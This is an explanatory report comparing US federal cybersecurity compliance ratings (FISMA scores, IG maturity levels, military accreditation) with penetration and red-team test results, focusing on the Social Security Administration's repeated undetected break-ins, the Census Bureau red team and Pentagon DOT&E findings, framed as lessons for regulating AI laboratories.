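# Federal cybersecurity compliance ratings and red-team results: how far they diverge and what that means for regulating AI laboratories

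## What do federal security ratings measure, and what does an adversarial test measure?

Each year, large US federal agencies receive a rating of their information security. The rating depends mostly on whether an agency has the safeguards and routines that federal rules require, such as an accurate inventory of its computers, a way of patching them and a plan for outages. In an adversarial test, testers attack an agency's network with its management's permission, roughly as a criminal group or foreign intelligence service would, and then report how far they got. Testers have still broken into some agencies that rated well. Regulators of AI developers have to choose between these two methods or combine them, and the federal government has used both for long enough to leave a record.

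### Who rates whom

The ratings go back to the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which Congress largely replaced in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Both laws are called FISMA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives a full account of who does what under the law in *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024).

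Each agency must run a documented, organisation-wide security program, with protection in proportion to the harm a break-in would cause. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the policy and reports the results to Congress every year. The Department of Homeland Security issues compulsory directives against particular threats through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards, including SP 800-53, the catalogue from which agencies draw their required safeguards, or controls. Every year the agency's inspector general (IG), who works inside the agency but independently of its management, evaluates whether the program is effective. An agency without an IG must hire an outside auditor.

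Three separate judgements come out of this machinery: a self-report, an approval for each computer system, and the IG's evaluation.

Each quarter, the agency's chief information officer completes the self-report, a questionnaire that GAO describes as hundreds of data requests. Most of the questions in CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024) call for counts: how many systems the agency operates, how many of them encrypt sensitive data, how many require a phishing-resistant login, and how many copies of Windows the agency runs that Microsoft no longer supports. CISA fills in some of the figures from its own monitoring tools, and the agency supplies the rest. The questionnaire includes a warning that meeting the metrics will not address every threat and that agencies will need further defenses.

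Approval of a single system is called accreditation or, in current usage, "authorization to operate". NIST's procedure has had seven steps since 2018, when a revision added a preparatory step before the earlier six. After that preparation, staff categorize the system by the worst harm its failure could do, select a matching baseline of controls, put the controls in place, and assess whether they work as intended. A senior official then decides whether to let the system run, and the agency monitors it for changes afterward. The official's decision is the accreditation itself, and legally it means only that the official explicitly accepts the known risks that remain. GAO found that 5,959 of the 6,218 systems at the 23 large civilian agencies had this approval in fiscal 2022, and that eleven agencies had approved every system they ran. Because nearly every system has the approval, it does little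 to distinguish strong systems from weak ones.

The IG's evaluation is the most useful of the three to compare with attacks, because someone outside the agency's management grades the whole agency. The IG often contracts the work to an accounting firm, which uses auditing methods. Brown & Company's *Independent Audit of the Council of the Inspectors General* (2026) is a typical case, though the client was the IGs' own coordinating council. The auditors interviewed key staff, read security policies, system plans and risk assessments, tested selected controls on samples they chose by judgement, and observed how the council looks for vulnerabilities. Their listed procedures did not include an attempt to break in. They rated the program effective but declined to give an opinion on the system's controls as a whole, because such an audit would not necessarily find every significant problem.

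### The percentage score of 2010 to 2012

Inspectors general have graded agencies in two quite different ways, and a good grade under one does not necessarily mean a good grade under the other.

Around 2010 to 2012, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a compliance score for each large agency, based on a review by the agency's inspector general (IG). OMB's *Fiscal Year 2011 Report to Congress* (2012) describes how IGs checked for 127 attributes that a proper program should have. These covered eleven program areas, including configuration management (keeping machines in an approved, patched state), incident response, security training, remote access, contingency planning and the oversight of contractors' systems. For each area, the IG then judged whether the agency's program was generally consistent with the requirements, needed significant improvement, or did not exist.

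OMB converted the answers into percentage scores. It explained the calculation in one line, saying it based the scores on the total number of areas with deficiencies. But in the published results, three agencies had compliant programs in all eleven areas and still scored between 94.8 and 98.8 percent, so non-compliance on individual attributes must have lowered scores too. This fits a change OMB made for 2011, when it first let IGs mark individual attributes as non-compliant within an area that passed, and adjusted the formula accordingly.

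The average score for fiscal 2011 was 72.8 percent. Seven agencies scored above 90, eight between 65 and 90, and eight below 65, with the lowest at 32.5. The Pentagon received no score because it had not supplied enough detail. A score of 95 percent meant that the IG had found nearly all of the required program elements in place, but it did not estimate how many attacks would fail.

Some scores also changed sharply between 2010 and 2011, with one agency gaining 32.1 points and another losing 36.6. The security of networks with thousands of machines seldom changes that fast, so part of the movement probably came from the revised form and from how each year's evaluators interpreted it. OMB acknowledged a similar problem in the agencies' self-reports, where several agencies had misread a question about detecting incidents and submitted wrong figures for 2010.

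### The five-level scale of today

The current scale grades maturity, which is how far an organisation has made a practice routine and self-correcting. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), guidance that OMB developed with the IGs' council, lists the levels.

| Level | Name | What the IG has to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to events as they come |
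| 2 | Defined | Written policies that staff do not follow consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks measures of whether they work |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency collects such measures across the organisation and changes its practice in response |
| 5 | Optimized | The practices are routine throughout and keep up with new threats and technology |

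OMB treats Level 4 and above as an effective level of security. Level 4 describes a well-run management process, in which an agency measures its own performance and acts on the measurements. The definition does not require that the agency's defenses stop an intruder.

For fiscal 2025 the IGs graded 25 metrics. Twenty were core metrics, which they assess every year, and five were supplemental ones, new that year and mostly about governance. A typical core metric concerns how complete and accurate the agency's inventory of its information systems is. The metrics fall under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Until fiscal 2022 an IG took the level that occurred most often as the rating. Since fiscal 2023 IGs have averaged the levels instead, with core and supplemental metrics kept apart. In the guidance's own example, an agency with two functions at Level 3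 and three at Level 4 comes out at

(3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.6.

The guidance forbids automatic rounding, so 3.6 is neither a pass nor a fail until the IG decides. (An average can also hide one very weak point behind several strong ones.) OMB has tried out a weighted version in the background, which counts eight "foundational" metrics, mostly on governance and inventories, twice as heavily as the remaining core metrics:

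(2 × foundational average + remaining core average) / 3.

OMB and the IGs' council had planned a thorough review of the metrics for fiscal 2026, but it did not lead to new ones in time. On March 17, 2026, they told IGs to use the 2025 metrics again, according to *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), an evaluation of a small environmental body by the Treasury's office of inspector general (OIG). A rating from the summer of 2026 therefore uses the same questions as one from 2025.

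The guidance that CISA publishes distinguishes a security program on paper from a secure network. It cites NIST's definition of an effective control as one that is in place correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome. It also encourages IGs to look at the practical impact of weak controls rather than just whether controls exist. But it lists penetration testing only as one of several "other data points", next to past audits and reported incidents, and only if a test happens to have been done during the review period. An IG can assess all 25 metrics and reach a verdict without any penetration test results.

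### What "effective" leaves to judgement

An IG may call a security program effective even if it falls short of the Level 4 threshold. AbilityOne OIG's *Evaluation of the Commission's FY 2025 FISMA* did so for the AbilityOne Commission, a small agency that steers federal purchasing towards employers of blind and disabled people. It rated the commission at Level 3, "consistently implemented", and concluded that its security program was effective. The same report recommended that the commission check all its laptops and desktops for unauthorized software and change its settings so that nobody could install any.

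The Gulf Coast council that Treasury OIG reported on shows why such leniency can be sensible. Its core metrics averaged 3.82, which its evaluators assessed as Level 4. They also called three of its six functions effective, although those stood at Level 3. The council has no servers, and its network is a set of laptops that reach the internet through a leased wireless access point, so statistical measures of its own performance would add little to its safety.

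Discretion is a bigger problem when comparing large agencies. In fiscal 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education were both at Level 3 in all five of the functions then in use, but EPA was rated "effective" and Education "not effective". In 2022 GAO objected to this sort of inconsistency and recommended an overall scale more precise than a yes or no. OMB refused, and its director wrote in December 2023 that the existing scale was precise enough and left room for context. Both positions have some merit. The levels for each function do carry more information than the yes or no, but GAO counts the yes-or-no ratings when it tells Congress how the government is doing.

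### Most large agencies do not rate well

GAO found that inspectors general rated only 8 of the 23 large civilian agencies effective in fiscal 2022, up from 5 the year before. No year from 2017 to 2022 had more than 8. The weakest function in 2022 was detection, the ability to notice an intruder. The figures exclude the Pentagon, which classifies its FISMA results.

GAO's tally stops at fiscal 2022, and individual evaluations for fiscal 2025 are mixed. The Department of Health and Human Services received its sixth "not effective" rating in a row. HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* (2026) records the rating and notes that the department missed Level 4 in all six functions. At the Small Business Administration (SBA), evaluators found nine of ten subject areas below the baseline for effective controls. USAID, the foreign aid agency, had an effective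 program, according to USAID OIG's *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program*, which covers the period up to April 14, 2025. The Pentagon still has no public rating. DoW OIG's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), from the inspector general of what is now the Department of War, makes recommendations but says its results do not fully represent the overall rating.

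OMB ran a separate assessment in those years, with much more favorable results than the IGs'. PubKGroup's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* reports that 72 agencies were "managing risk", up from 62 in fiscal 2018 and 33 in fiscal 2017. That count includes many small agencies, so it does not directly contradict the IGs. Still, a claim that an agency "passed" its security review is ambiguous unless it names the review.

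### What testers do instead

In an adversarial test, skilled people try to reach something that the organisation wants to protect. An automated scan that lists missing patches is not an adversarial test, because nobody tries to exploit the weaknesses it finds. Tests differ in where the testers start, what they are trying to reach and what they hand over at the end, and a reader needs to know all three to interpret a result.

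A penetration test has a limited scope, such as one web application or the internet-facing machines of one office. The testers start from an agreed list of targets and sometimes get a login or a network diagram to save time. They look for as many exploitable weaknesses as the schedule allows, and they exploit the serious ones to prove they are real. The client gets a list of weaknesses ranked by severity, with advice on fixing them. The list usually doesn't show whether the defenders would have noticed a real intruder, because they often knew about the test in advance.

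A red team imitates a particular kind of attacker against a whole organisation. GAO defines it as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an agency's security. The team starts with roughly what that adversary would have, which may be only public information and some staff email addresses, and usually only a few senior people know about the exercise. It picks an objective, such as administrator rights over the entire network or the contents of one database, and needs to find only one route to it. Its report is mostly a narrative of how the team got in, how it moved from machine to machine, what it reached, and when (if ever) the defenders reacted. The report will mostly omit weaknesses that the team did not need.

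An assumed-breach test starts inside the network. The agency gives the testers a foothold, perhaps an ordinary employee's account or a laptop that already runs their software, on the reasoning that some employee will sooner or later open the wrong attachment. The testers then try to spread from there to something valuable. This tests the internal barriers and alarms, but not how hard it would have been to get the foothold. In practice, one test can mix types. A red team whose phishing emails fail may ask for a foothold so it can use the remaining weeks, and someone who reads only "full compromise" in a summary may not realize the team was given one.

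Adversarial tests are much rarer than ratings. In fiscal 2022, 13 of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's figures had a red team, and 318 systems, about 5 percent, went through a red-team exercise. Twenty percent of systems underwent what GAO calls ground truth testing, a broader category that uses automated checks to determine whether controls are actually in place.

### What counts as a gap

A matched pair is a rating and an adversarial test result for the same organization from about the same period. A pair shows a gap when the rating was good and the attack succeeded.

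A rating counts as good by the standard of its own scale: a compliance score of about 90 percent or more in the years when scores were percentages, an IG's verdict of "effective" since then, or accreditation where the test concerned a single system. An attack counts as successful if the testers reached a target that the organisation meant to protect; a list of unpatched machines is not enough. The rating and the test should cover the same body, but the match is looser when an IG grades a whole department and testers attack one bureau, as they often do. The dates should also be close, because an agency can replace much of its equipment or security staff within a couple of years.

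When testers break into an agency with a poor rating, the two assessments agree. This is the usual case because few large agencies rate well. Real break-ins by criminals or foreign states are also evidence about security, but they do not make matched pairs with ratings, because outsiders rarely know how many attackers failed or what resources the attackers had. In any year from 2017 to 2022, at most eight large civilian agencies were rated "effective", so there are few cases in which a red team could have contradicted a good rating.

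## Which agencies scored well and were still penetrated?

The clearest case is the Social Security Administration (SSA), which keeps records on nearly every American. Its compliance scores for fiscal 2011 to 2013 were among the best in government. In each of those years, auditors working for its inspector general took control of its Windows network, and nobody at the agency noticed. A red team later did much the same at the Census Bureau, but the Bureau had no good compliance rating of its own.

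### The matched pairs

In the table below, a good rating (at least 90 percent, or "effective") and a successful attack count as a gap only if they concern the same named body in the same federal fiscal year (October to September). Rows that fail one of these conditions are included for comparison.

Several rows mention a Windows domain, a group of computers and user accounts that the same administrators manage. Someone with administrator rights over a domain can generally read files, reset passwords and install software on any machine in it, so testers often try to get those rights.

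| Body and fiscal year | Rating | Test | Starting position | What the testers reached | Did defenders notice? | Gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, 2011 | 96.9% | Auditors' penetration test | Inside | Control of the Windows network | No | Yes |
| SSA, 2012 | 98% | Auditors' penetration test, different method | Inside | Control of the Windows network; many personal records | No | Yes |
| SSA, 2013 | 96% or more | Auditors' penetration test | Inside | The Windows domain, two servers, access to the mainframe | No | Yes |
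| SSA, 2015 | 84% | Auditors' penetration test | Inside, after failing from outside | Broad network privileges; personal information | No | No, score too low |
| SSA, 2015 (August) | 84% | Homeland Security test | Inside, after failing from outside | Control of the system; personal information | Disputed | No, score too low |
| Census Bureau, August 2021 to March 2022 | Only as part of the Commerce Department | Red team | Inside, after failing from outside | A domain administrator account; personal information | No | Unproven |
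| SSA, 2025 | Level 3, "not effective" | Auditors' penetration tests | Inside and outside | Withheld | Withheld | No, rating too low |

The three clear pairs all come from one agency, one network and one audit firm, so they are closer to one case observed three times than to three independent cases. Three is also a minimum, because other agencies with high scores ran tests in those years, and some of the results may be in audit reports that nobody has compared with the scores.

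### Social Security's scores and its auditors' break-ins

The White House budget office gave the Social Security Administration (SSA) 100 percent for fiscal 2010, the only perfect score that year. It gave SSA 96.9 percent for fiscal 2011, second only to the National Science Foundation, according to the *Fiscal Year 2011 Report to Congress*. In the White House's *Fiscal Year 2012 Report to Congress* (2013), SSA scored 98 percent, one point behind the three leaders. The average that year was 76 percent.

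OMB computed these scores from answers that SSA's own inspector general (IG) supplied. *The Social Security Administration's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Management Act* (2012) contains the IG's full opinion for that year, which is much less favorable than the 98 percent score. The IG found all eleven required programs in place, with the vast majority of the attributes on the government's list, and called SSA's security program "generally consistent" with FISMA. But the IG also declared a "significant deficiency", OMB's term for a weakness so serious that the agency's head and outside agencies must be told and repairs must start immediately or almost immediately.

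The IG identified the problem and reported both judgements, but OMB's table showed only SSA's 98. The score left out the IG's overall conclusion because it counted deficiencies in required programs, and SSA had all of those programs.

The deficiency finding rested partly on a penetration test. Grant Thornton, the accounting firm that audited SSA's financial statements, tested the agency's network from the inside as part of its audit, and the IG drew on that work for the FISMA evaluation. In 2012, for the second year in a row, the testers got into restricted information and took control of the Windows network. They used a different method from the year before, and this time they also obtained many records containing personal information. The IG did not publish either method in detail but disclosed that some misconfigured internal web pages let the testers read security information and personal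 data.

Grant Thornton criticised SSA for doing too little testing of its own, and said that an intruder might go unnoticed without a serious testing program. The budget figures are consistent with that criticism. In the White House report for 2012, SSA reported spending $167.2 million on security, of which about $968,000, or 0.6 percent, was for testing. The share across the large agencies was about 1 percent.

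The audit found other problems that an attacker could have used. SSA lacked a thorough way of reviewing privileged programs, which can bypass ordinary security, on its mainframe, the central computer that handles benefit records. Some programmers could reach live benefit data without going through the procedure meant to limit and record such access. Grant Thornton found no unauthorized changes to the data, but it judged that the weaknesses together amounted to a "material weakness", an accounting term for a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the financial statements will go uncorrected.

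SSA's managers replied that other safeguards made up for the weak ones. That can be a fair defense, since a flaw on one machine matters less if something else stops an attacker from using it. But the auditors checked some of those other safeguards and found problems there too. A contractor's employee kept physical access to SSA buildings for about a year after the agency deemed that person unsuitable for the work. Someone also used a dismissed employee's login at an office that decides disability claims, although SSA confirmed that no transactions had gone through.

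### The third break-in

*The Social Security Administration's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Management Act* (2013), from the SSA Office of the Inspector General, presents the findings of Grant Thornton, which carried out the whole FISMA evaluation for fiscal 2013. The testers combined software flaws, misconfigured machines and restricted information they had come across to take over two servers and the Windows domain and get access to the mainframe. Grant Thornton reported that this was the third year in a row it had taken control of the Windows system without being detected.

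SSA fixed the software flaws that the testers had used in 2013 and wrote configuration standards for that software. But it still had no agency-wide procedure for finding weaknesses, ranking them and confirming the repairs, and it was not fully using one of its main scanning tools. These gaps probably explain much of the streak. An agency that repairs only the flaws in a tester's report will still have others, which the next year's testers can use.

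The same evaluation also shows that a successful attack could have little effect on the checklist results. Grant Thornton recorded negative answers on six items. Four concerned configuration management, including slow repair of flaws that scans had found, and two concerned user access, including accounts that stayed open after people no longer needed them. The checklist therefore included plausible causes of the break-in, but the evaluation still found all the program areas generally consistent with the requirements.

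The 2013 score comes from a less direct source, a summary of SSA's scores that House Oversight Committee chairman Jason Chaffetz gave at a May 2016 hearing (transcript in the committee's *Social Security Administration*, 2017). He said that SSA had scored at least 96 percent in three of the last four years and had dropped 12 points to 84 in fiscal 2015. By his account, then, the 2013 score was at least 96.

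SSA scored 100 percent in 2010, the year before testers first took over its network. The IG wrote in 2012 that the testers had succeeded for the second year in a row, which puts their first success in 2011.

The testers succeeded three times in these years, using at least two methods, and went undetected each time. That is hard to blame on bad luck or one unpatched machine. But these were internal tests, so they did not show whether an outsider could get onto the network.

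### Homeland Security's test in 2015

Two teams tested SSA in fiscal 2015, and both tried to break in from outside. Neither succeeded, according to the agency's chief information officer, Robert Klopp, and Chaffetz agreed that SSA deserved credit for this. SSA then let the testers in so they could look for weaknesses inside.

One of the tests was Grant Thornton's annual test of the Social Security Administration (SSA). It was part of a review published in November 2015 that found weaknesses in continuous monitoring, access management and incident response, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Committee Probes Social Security's Vulnerability to Hackers* (2016). *Social Security Administration*, the House Oversight Committee's background note for the hearing, adds that SSA failed to detect the test.

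Chaffetz told the hearing that this was the first time testers had gone completely undetected. That conflicts with Grant Thornton's 2013 written statement, which describes three undetected takeovers in a row. The firm ran the tests itself, so its account is the better evidence.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the other test in August 2015, at SSA's request. Once inside, the DHS team raised its privileges until it controlled the entire system, according to Representative Will Hurd, who chaired the committee's subcommittee on information technology. The team also saw and copied personal information. Chaffetz said the team had also gotten data out of the network, but Klopp replied that he was not aware of this.

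Chaffetz read out a passage in which the DHS team said it was apprehensive about rigorously scanning SSA's mainframe because of its "fragile operating posture", according to Federal News Network's *Frustrated House committee slams SSA's cyber protection programs*. Most of SSA's 127 major databases were on mainframes, so the test did not reach much of the agency's most valuable data. The absence of a mainframe break-in in the DHS findings is therefore no evidence that the mainframe was safe.

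SSA's fiscal 2015 score of 84 percent is too low to count as good under the matching rule, so that year does not qualify as a gap between score and test. But SSA did well on other compliance measures. Marti Eckert, the agency's chief information security officer, testified that SSA ranked sixth of the 24 large agencies on FISMA compliance. It met all nine of the government's shared cybersecurity goals, and a DHS scorecard showed no critical vulnerabilities. Eckert attributed the lower score partly to a change in how OMB calculated it. Hurd was angry that the agency could claim to meet all nine goals after testers had taken control of its system. Anyone who relied on those goals to judge SSA's security would have been misled.

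Klopp defended the agency, saying that SSA wanted testers to find weaknesses, so it let them in and, when they got stuck, switched off a defense so they could take another step. On this account, a long list of findings partly reflects how much help the testers had. Klopp said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever entered SSA's network and taken data out without help from the agency or advance knowledge of its defenses.

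The testers' failure to break in from outside counts in SSA's favor. The agency also deserves some credit for inviting DHS in, since it risked having to explain a bad result. Klopp's assurance about real intruders is less persuasive, because an agency can only know of the break-ins it detects, and SSA had failed to detect its own auditors at least four times, in 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2015.

### What the inspector general was not told

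SSA's deputy inspector general, Gale Stallworth Stone, told the hearing that the agency had briefed her office on the DHS test in September 2015. The briefing suggested that the testers had found no personal information, but according to DHS's written report, dated September 28, 2015, they had. Her office learned of the report only when the committee's staff mentioned it, and obtained a copy two or three days before the hearing, almost eight months after DHS had finished it.

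The IG published its fiscal 2015 evaluation of SSA in November 2015 without having seen the DHS report. Eckert suggested that the briefing had taken place before the final report was ready, while the acting commissioner, Carolyn Colvin, said that the failure to pass the report on must have been an oversight. Stone said that the two offices normally worked well together, and that she already knew about the underlying weakness because her own contractors had also reached personal information during their test.

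The public version of that year's evaluation left out the technical details of the network weaknesses. In her *Statement for the Record*, Stone explained that the IG had put them in a separate letter with limited distribution, because publishing them might weaken the controls further. As in 2012, she described the program as generally consistent with FISMA and reported a significant deficiency.

Eckert told the hearing that SSA had acted on DHS's recommendations, of which there were about nine, and had fixed the specific flaws DHS found. After the hearing she argued that SSA was more secure than the committee had suggested, according to CyberScoop. Klopp wrote in *Statement of Robert Klopp* that the agency also expanded its own penetration testing across the organisation in fiscal 2016. A new DHS test was under way at the time of the hearing, and Klopp said its testers were having a harder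 time with some things but had also found new weaknesses. Klopp was responsible for the systems he was describing, and he gave no figures.

### From 98 percent to "not effective"

SSA now rates badly. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that evaluated the agency for fiscal 2025, concluded that its security program was not effective, in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Information Security Program and Practices* (2025). On the core metrics, the six functions scored 2.00 for govern, 2.00 for identify, 3.00 for protect, 2.50 for detect, 4.00 for respond and 2.00 for recover. The average is

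(2.00 + 2.00 + 3.00 + 2.50 + 4.00 + 2.00) / 6 = 2.58,

which Ernst & Young assessed as Level 3 overall. Only the response function reached Level 4.

SSA failed at detection when Grant Thornton tested it, and evaluators have also graded its detection poorly on the current scale. It was at Level 2 from fiscal 2021 to 2024 and rose to Level 3 in 2025. Configuration management, the other weak point in the old tests, rose to Level 3 in 2023 but fell back to Level 2 in 2025.

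SSA's published rating has probably moved closer to what the auditors thought all along. The IG was already reporting a significant deficiency in 2012, so its written opinion has changed less than the headline rating. The current scale also sets a much higher bar than the old one, so the change in rating does not mean that SSA's security collapsed between 2012 and 2025.

It is harder to say whether the rating has also moved closer to what testers find. Ernst & Young ran internal, external, wireless and cloud penetration tests in 2025, but the public summary discloses only that security testing "identified deficiencies". The IG sent the detailed findings to SSA's management separately, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers took over the Windows domain again or the defenders caught them on the first day.

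### The Census Bureau red team

From August 2021 to March 2022, a red team working for the Commerce Department's inspector general attacked the department's Census Bureau. The team failed to get in from outside, so the Bureau gave it a foothold. The team then took over a domain administrator account and reached personal information without being detected. The inspector general concluded that the Bureau's defenses were not effective against a simulated real-world attack, according to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*.

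The Bureau objected to the claim of unauthorized access because it had knowingly let the team into its systems. Klopp had made a similar defense for SSA, with the same strengths and limits. The Bureau was right that the team did not break through its outer defenses. But it had agreed only to a foothold, and its staff should have noticed the testers moving from there to a domain administrator account, regardless of who had let them in.

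The case is an incomplete comparison of a rating with a red-team result, because the FISMA rating covers the whole Commerce Department. If Commerce was rated well in those years, the comparison would still be loose at best, and if it was rated poorly, the two assessments agreed. The department's fiscal 2012 score of 61 percent is a decade too old to help. OMB also computed it by a modified method because the IG had reviewed only some of the attributes.

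There is some evidence that weak detection at Commerce went beyond one bureau. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* found that security tools at the department's headquarters office were not properly configured to detect incidents, and that the office handled a simulated incident badly. The evaluation covered how defenders responded and does not describe testers reaching a protected target, so it is background to the Census case rather than a second example of an agency that scored well and was still penetrated.

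### Poorly rated agencies that testers also broke into

Testers have broken into agencies with bad ratings too. They succeeded at the Department of Education in fiscal 2011, when its score of 57.5 percent would have led a reader to expect weak security, and again in fiscal 2015. They have also broken into parts of the Interior Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, which scored 42.2 and 50.9 percent in 2011.

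Education's problems lasted for years. According to Federal News Network, a department official later told Congress that Education had spent several years installing systems to detect unauthorized devices and prevent data leaks because it had too few security specialists. He expected the new systems to resolve 90 percent of the IG's repeat findings that year.

These cases offer only modest support for the ratings. If testers can take over most agencies once inside, they will take over most badly rated ones too, even if the ratings were random. A fair comparison needs well-rated agencies where testers failed. The nearest examples are the external attempts on SSA in 2015 and on the Census Bureau, but neither agency clearly had a good rating at the time. No clear pair in the table shows testers starting inside a well-rated agency and failing.

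The date of a test can also decide whether it counts as a gap between an agency's score and its actual security. Interior scored 24.6 percent in 2010, 42.2 percent in 2011 and 92 percent in 2012. A break-in there in the summer of 2011 would have been consistent with the low score, but the same break-in a few months later would have counted as a gap. Because scores can change this much in a year, it is unsafe to match a test with a score from even one year before or after.

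### Which tests become public

Six agencies scored 90 percent or more in fiscal 2010, seven in 2011 and eight in 2012, for a total of 21 high annual scores across ten agencies. The table matches only two of the 21, SSA's for 2011 and 2012, with a known test result. SSA's third pair of score and test result is from 2013, so it isn't counted here. A success rate of two out of two would be meaningless because the 2011 and 2012 cases were not chosen at random.

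A lack of testing does not explain most of the missing cases. In fiscal 2012, 22 of the 24 large agencies ran controlled penetration tests, according to the White House report, so at least six of the eight high scorers must have run one. OMB published the share of the testers' activity that each agency's security center detected. The average was 63 percent, and almost half of the agencies reported detecting at least 98 percent. But OMB did not publish what the testers reached, and a detection rate alone doesn't show whether an agency's defenses succeeded, because the agency might detect nearly everything and still miss the one step that mattered.

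The newer maturity ratings provide no clear case of an agency that scored well and was still penetrated, partly because some test results are secret. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development restricted publication of a penetration test from fiscal 2024, and the Social Security Administration's inspector general withheld the detailed results for 2025. CISA published a long account of SILENTSHIELD, its red-team exercise at a federal agency, but did not name the agency, so nobody can match the result with a rating. These decisions are defensible because a detailed test report shows an attacker where to start, and the agency may need months to make the repairs.

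Restricted publication skews the sample, but the direction is unclear. If inspectors general mostly hold back the worst results, the public record makes well-rated agencies look safer than they are. But successful defenses may also stay out of sight, even when they aren't classified, because they give congressional committees little reason to hold hearings and newspapers little to print. That would skew the record the other way. SSA's case became known because its IG published the results in 2012 and 2013 and committee staff uncovered the existence of the DHS report in 2016.

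An agency's reputation also depends on how often it is tested and how frank its inspector general is. The same firm tested SSA's network year after year, and SSA's inspector general published the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security all scored 99 percent in 2012, one point above SSA. The scores alone are no reason to think that testers would have had less success against those agencies' networks than against SSA's.

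## Were accredited military systems harder to break into?

Social Security's undetected break-ins all happened on one network, so they can't show how often networks with good paperwork have weak defenses. The Pentagon has a much broader record. Its Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of new weapons, and since fiscal 2003 Congress has also required the office to assess the networks that military commands use every day. Its unclassified annual reports cover hundreds of these tests. Most of the systems met the main security requirements, but red teams still got into many of them. Patching and proper configuration did make entry harder, and by 2016 they were usually enough to keep out attackers with limited skills.

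### How a military system earns approval

The Pentagon has accredited its systems under three successive procedures. The first, the Defense Information Technology Security Certification and Accreditation Process (DITSCAP), dates from 1997. Under it, a system's builders agreed in writing with an accrediting official on the system's purpose and security requirements. Evaluators checked the finished system against that agreement, and the official decided whether it could run.

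In 2007 the Pentagon replaced DITSCAP with DIACAP, the DoD Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process, which left less open to negotiation. Each system had to meet controls from a standard list, chosen by how much military missions relied on the system and how sensitive its data was. Evaluators marked each control as compliant or not and graded the weaknesses by severity. The official could then grant full authorization, grant a short interim authorization, allow testing only, or refuse. In 2014 the Pentagon moved to the Risk Management Framework, the NIST procedure that civilian agencies already used.

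Unlike accreditation, a Command Cyber Readiness Inspection covered the networks of a whole base or headquarters. Inspectors scanned machines for missing patches, compared their settings with the Pentagon's configuration guides, checked physical security, and looked at whether the site had carried out Cyber Command's orders. They combined the results into a percentage score. A high score meant that the site kept its machines in the required state. The inspectors did not try to break in, so the score said little about whether the staff would notice someone who did. (The Pentagon has been replacing both the framework and the inspections since 2024.)

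### Compliance above 85 percent, and successful attacks

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2014 offers the most direct comparison of compliance with attack results. Overall compliance with the relevant network security standards exceeded 85 percent that year. It had risen since 2013 in every area except two: security design and configuration, and identification and authentication, which includes passwords. Yet the networks' defenses were generally poor against dedicated red-team attacks. In every exercise DOT&E assessed, the red team put at least one military mission at high risk.

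The testers got in mostly through vulnerable web services and phishing emails, then used stolen logins to spread across networks. Passwords, part of this usual route, were also one of the two areas where compliance had not improved. DOT&E concluded that a dedicated attacker would probably get in unless compliance approached 100 percent, because a single default or weak password can expose a network.

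Some simple arithmetic shows why 85 percent, or even 99 percent, can be too low. Suppose a network has 300 accounts, each with a 99 percent chance of a sound password, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 passwords are sound is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. Real weaknesses are not independent, and one weak account may lead nowhere valuable, but an average level of compliance clearly says little about the weakest point.

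Two years later, DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016 made a similar comparison. Compliance had improved steadily for several years, and most of the systems and networks the office assessed met the key criteria, but red teams continued to compromise them and endanger critical missions during exercises. DOT&E explained the gap differently this time, writing that "mere compliance with cybersecurity controls is not enough" and that an effective defense also needs well-trained and well-equipped defenders.

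If the trouble is the missing 15 percent, the Pentagon should finish the checklist, but if compliance is insufficient even when complete, finishing it will still leave networks open to a good attacker. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The second has more support, because much of what red teams did after they got in didn't involve a missing control.

Neither comparison directly involves accreditation or inspection scores. DOT&E's chapters for fiscal 2014 to 2018 and for fiscal 2023 do not give a system's accreditation status, or a command's inspection score, alongside a red-team result for the same system or command, so they contain no matched pairs like those Social Security provided. DOT&E reports on individual commands in classified documents and publishes only general findings.

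The tested systems' accreditation must be inferred from the rules for fielding them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) explains that a military system, like a civilian one, needs an official's authorization before it enters operation. Networks that commands used every day should therefore have had this authorization. The inference is weaker for weapons still in development, which may have been authorized only for testing.

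### Where patching helped

The 2018 GAO report defines the Pentagon's four tiers of attackers. A nascent attacker has almost no organized capability. A limited attacker uses publicly available tools against easily accessible, unencrypted networks. A moderate attacker can write customized malware and reach more isolated networks. An advanced attacker runs long, complex operations with several sources of intelligence and may know the target in detail.

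The table shows how results changed over the years, but the kinds of tests and the way DOT&E counted them also changed, so the numbers indicate only the scale of the effort.

| Fiscal year | Tests | Signs of better defense | What red teams could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 21 weapons and other systems; 15 assessments of commands and services | Some beginner and intermediate exploits worked less often | Put at least one mission at high risk in every assessed exercise |
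| 2015 | 33 systems; 13 assessments | Up-to-date patches noticeably hindered entry | Often reach a position from which they could degrade missions |
| 2016 | About 40 systems; 12 assessments | First effective defenses against limited attackers | Stay undetected for long periods while imitating moderate attackers or weaker ones |
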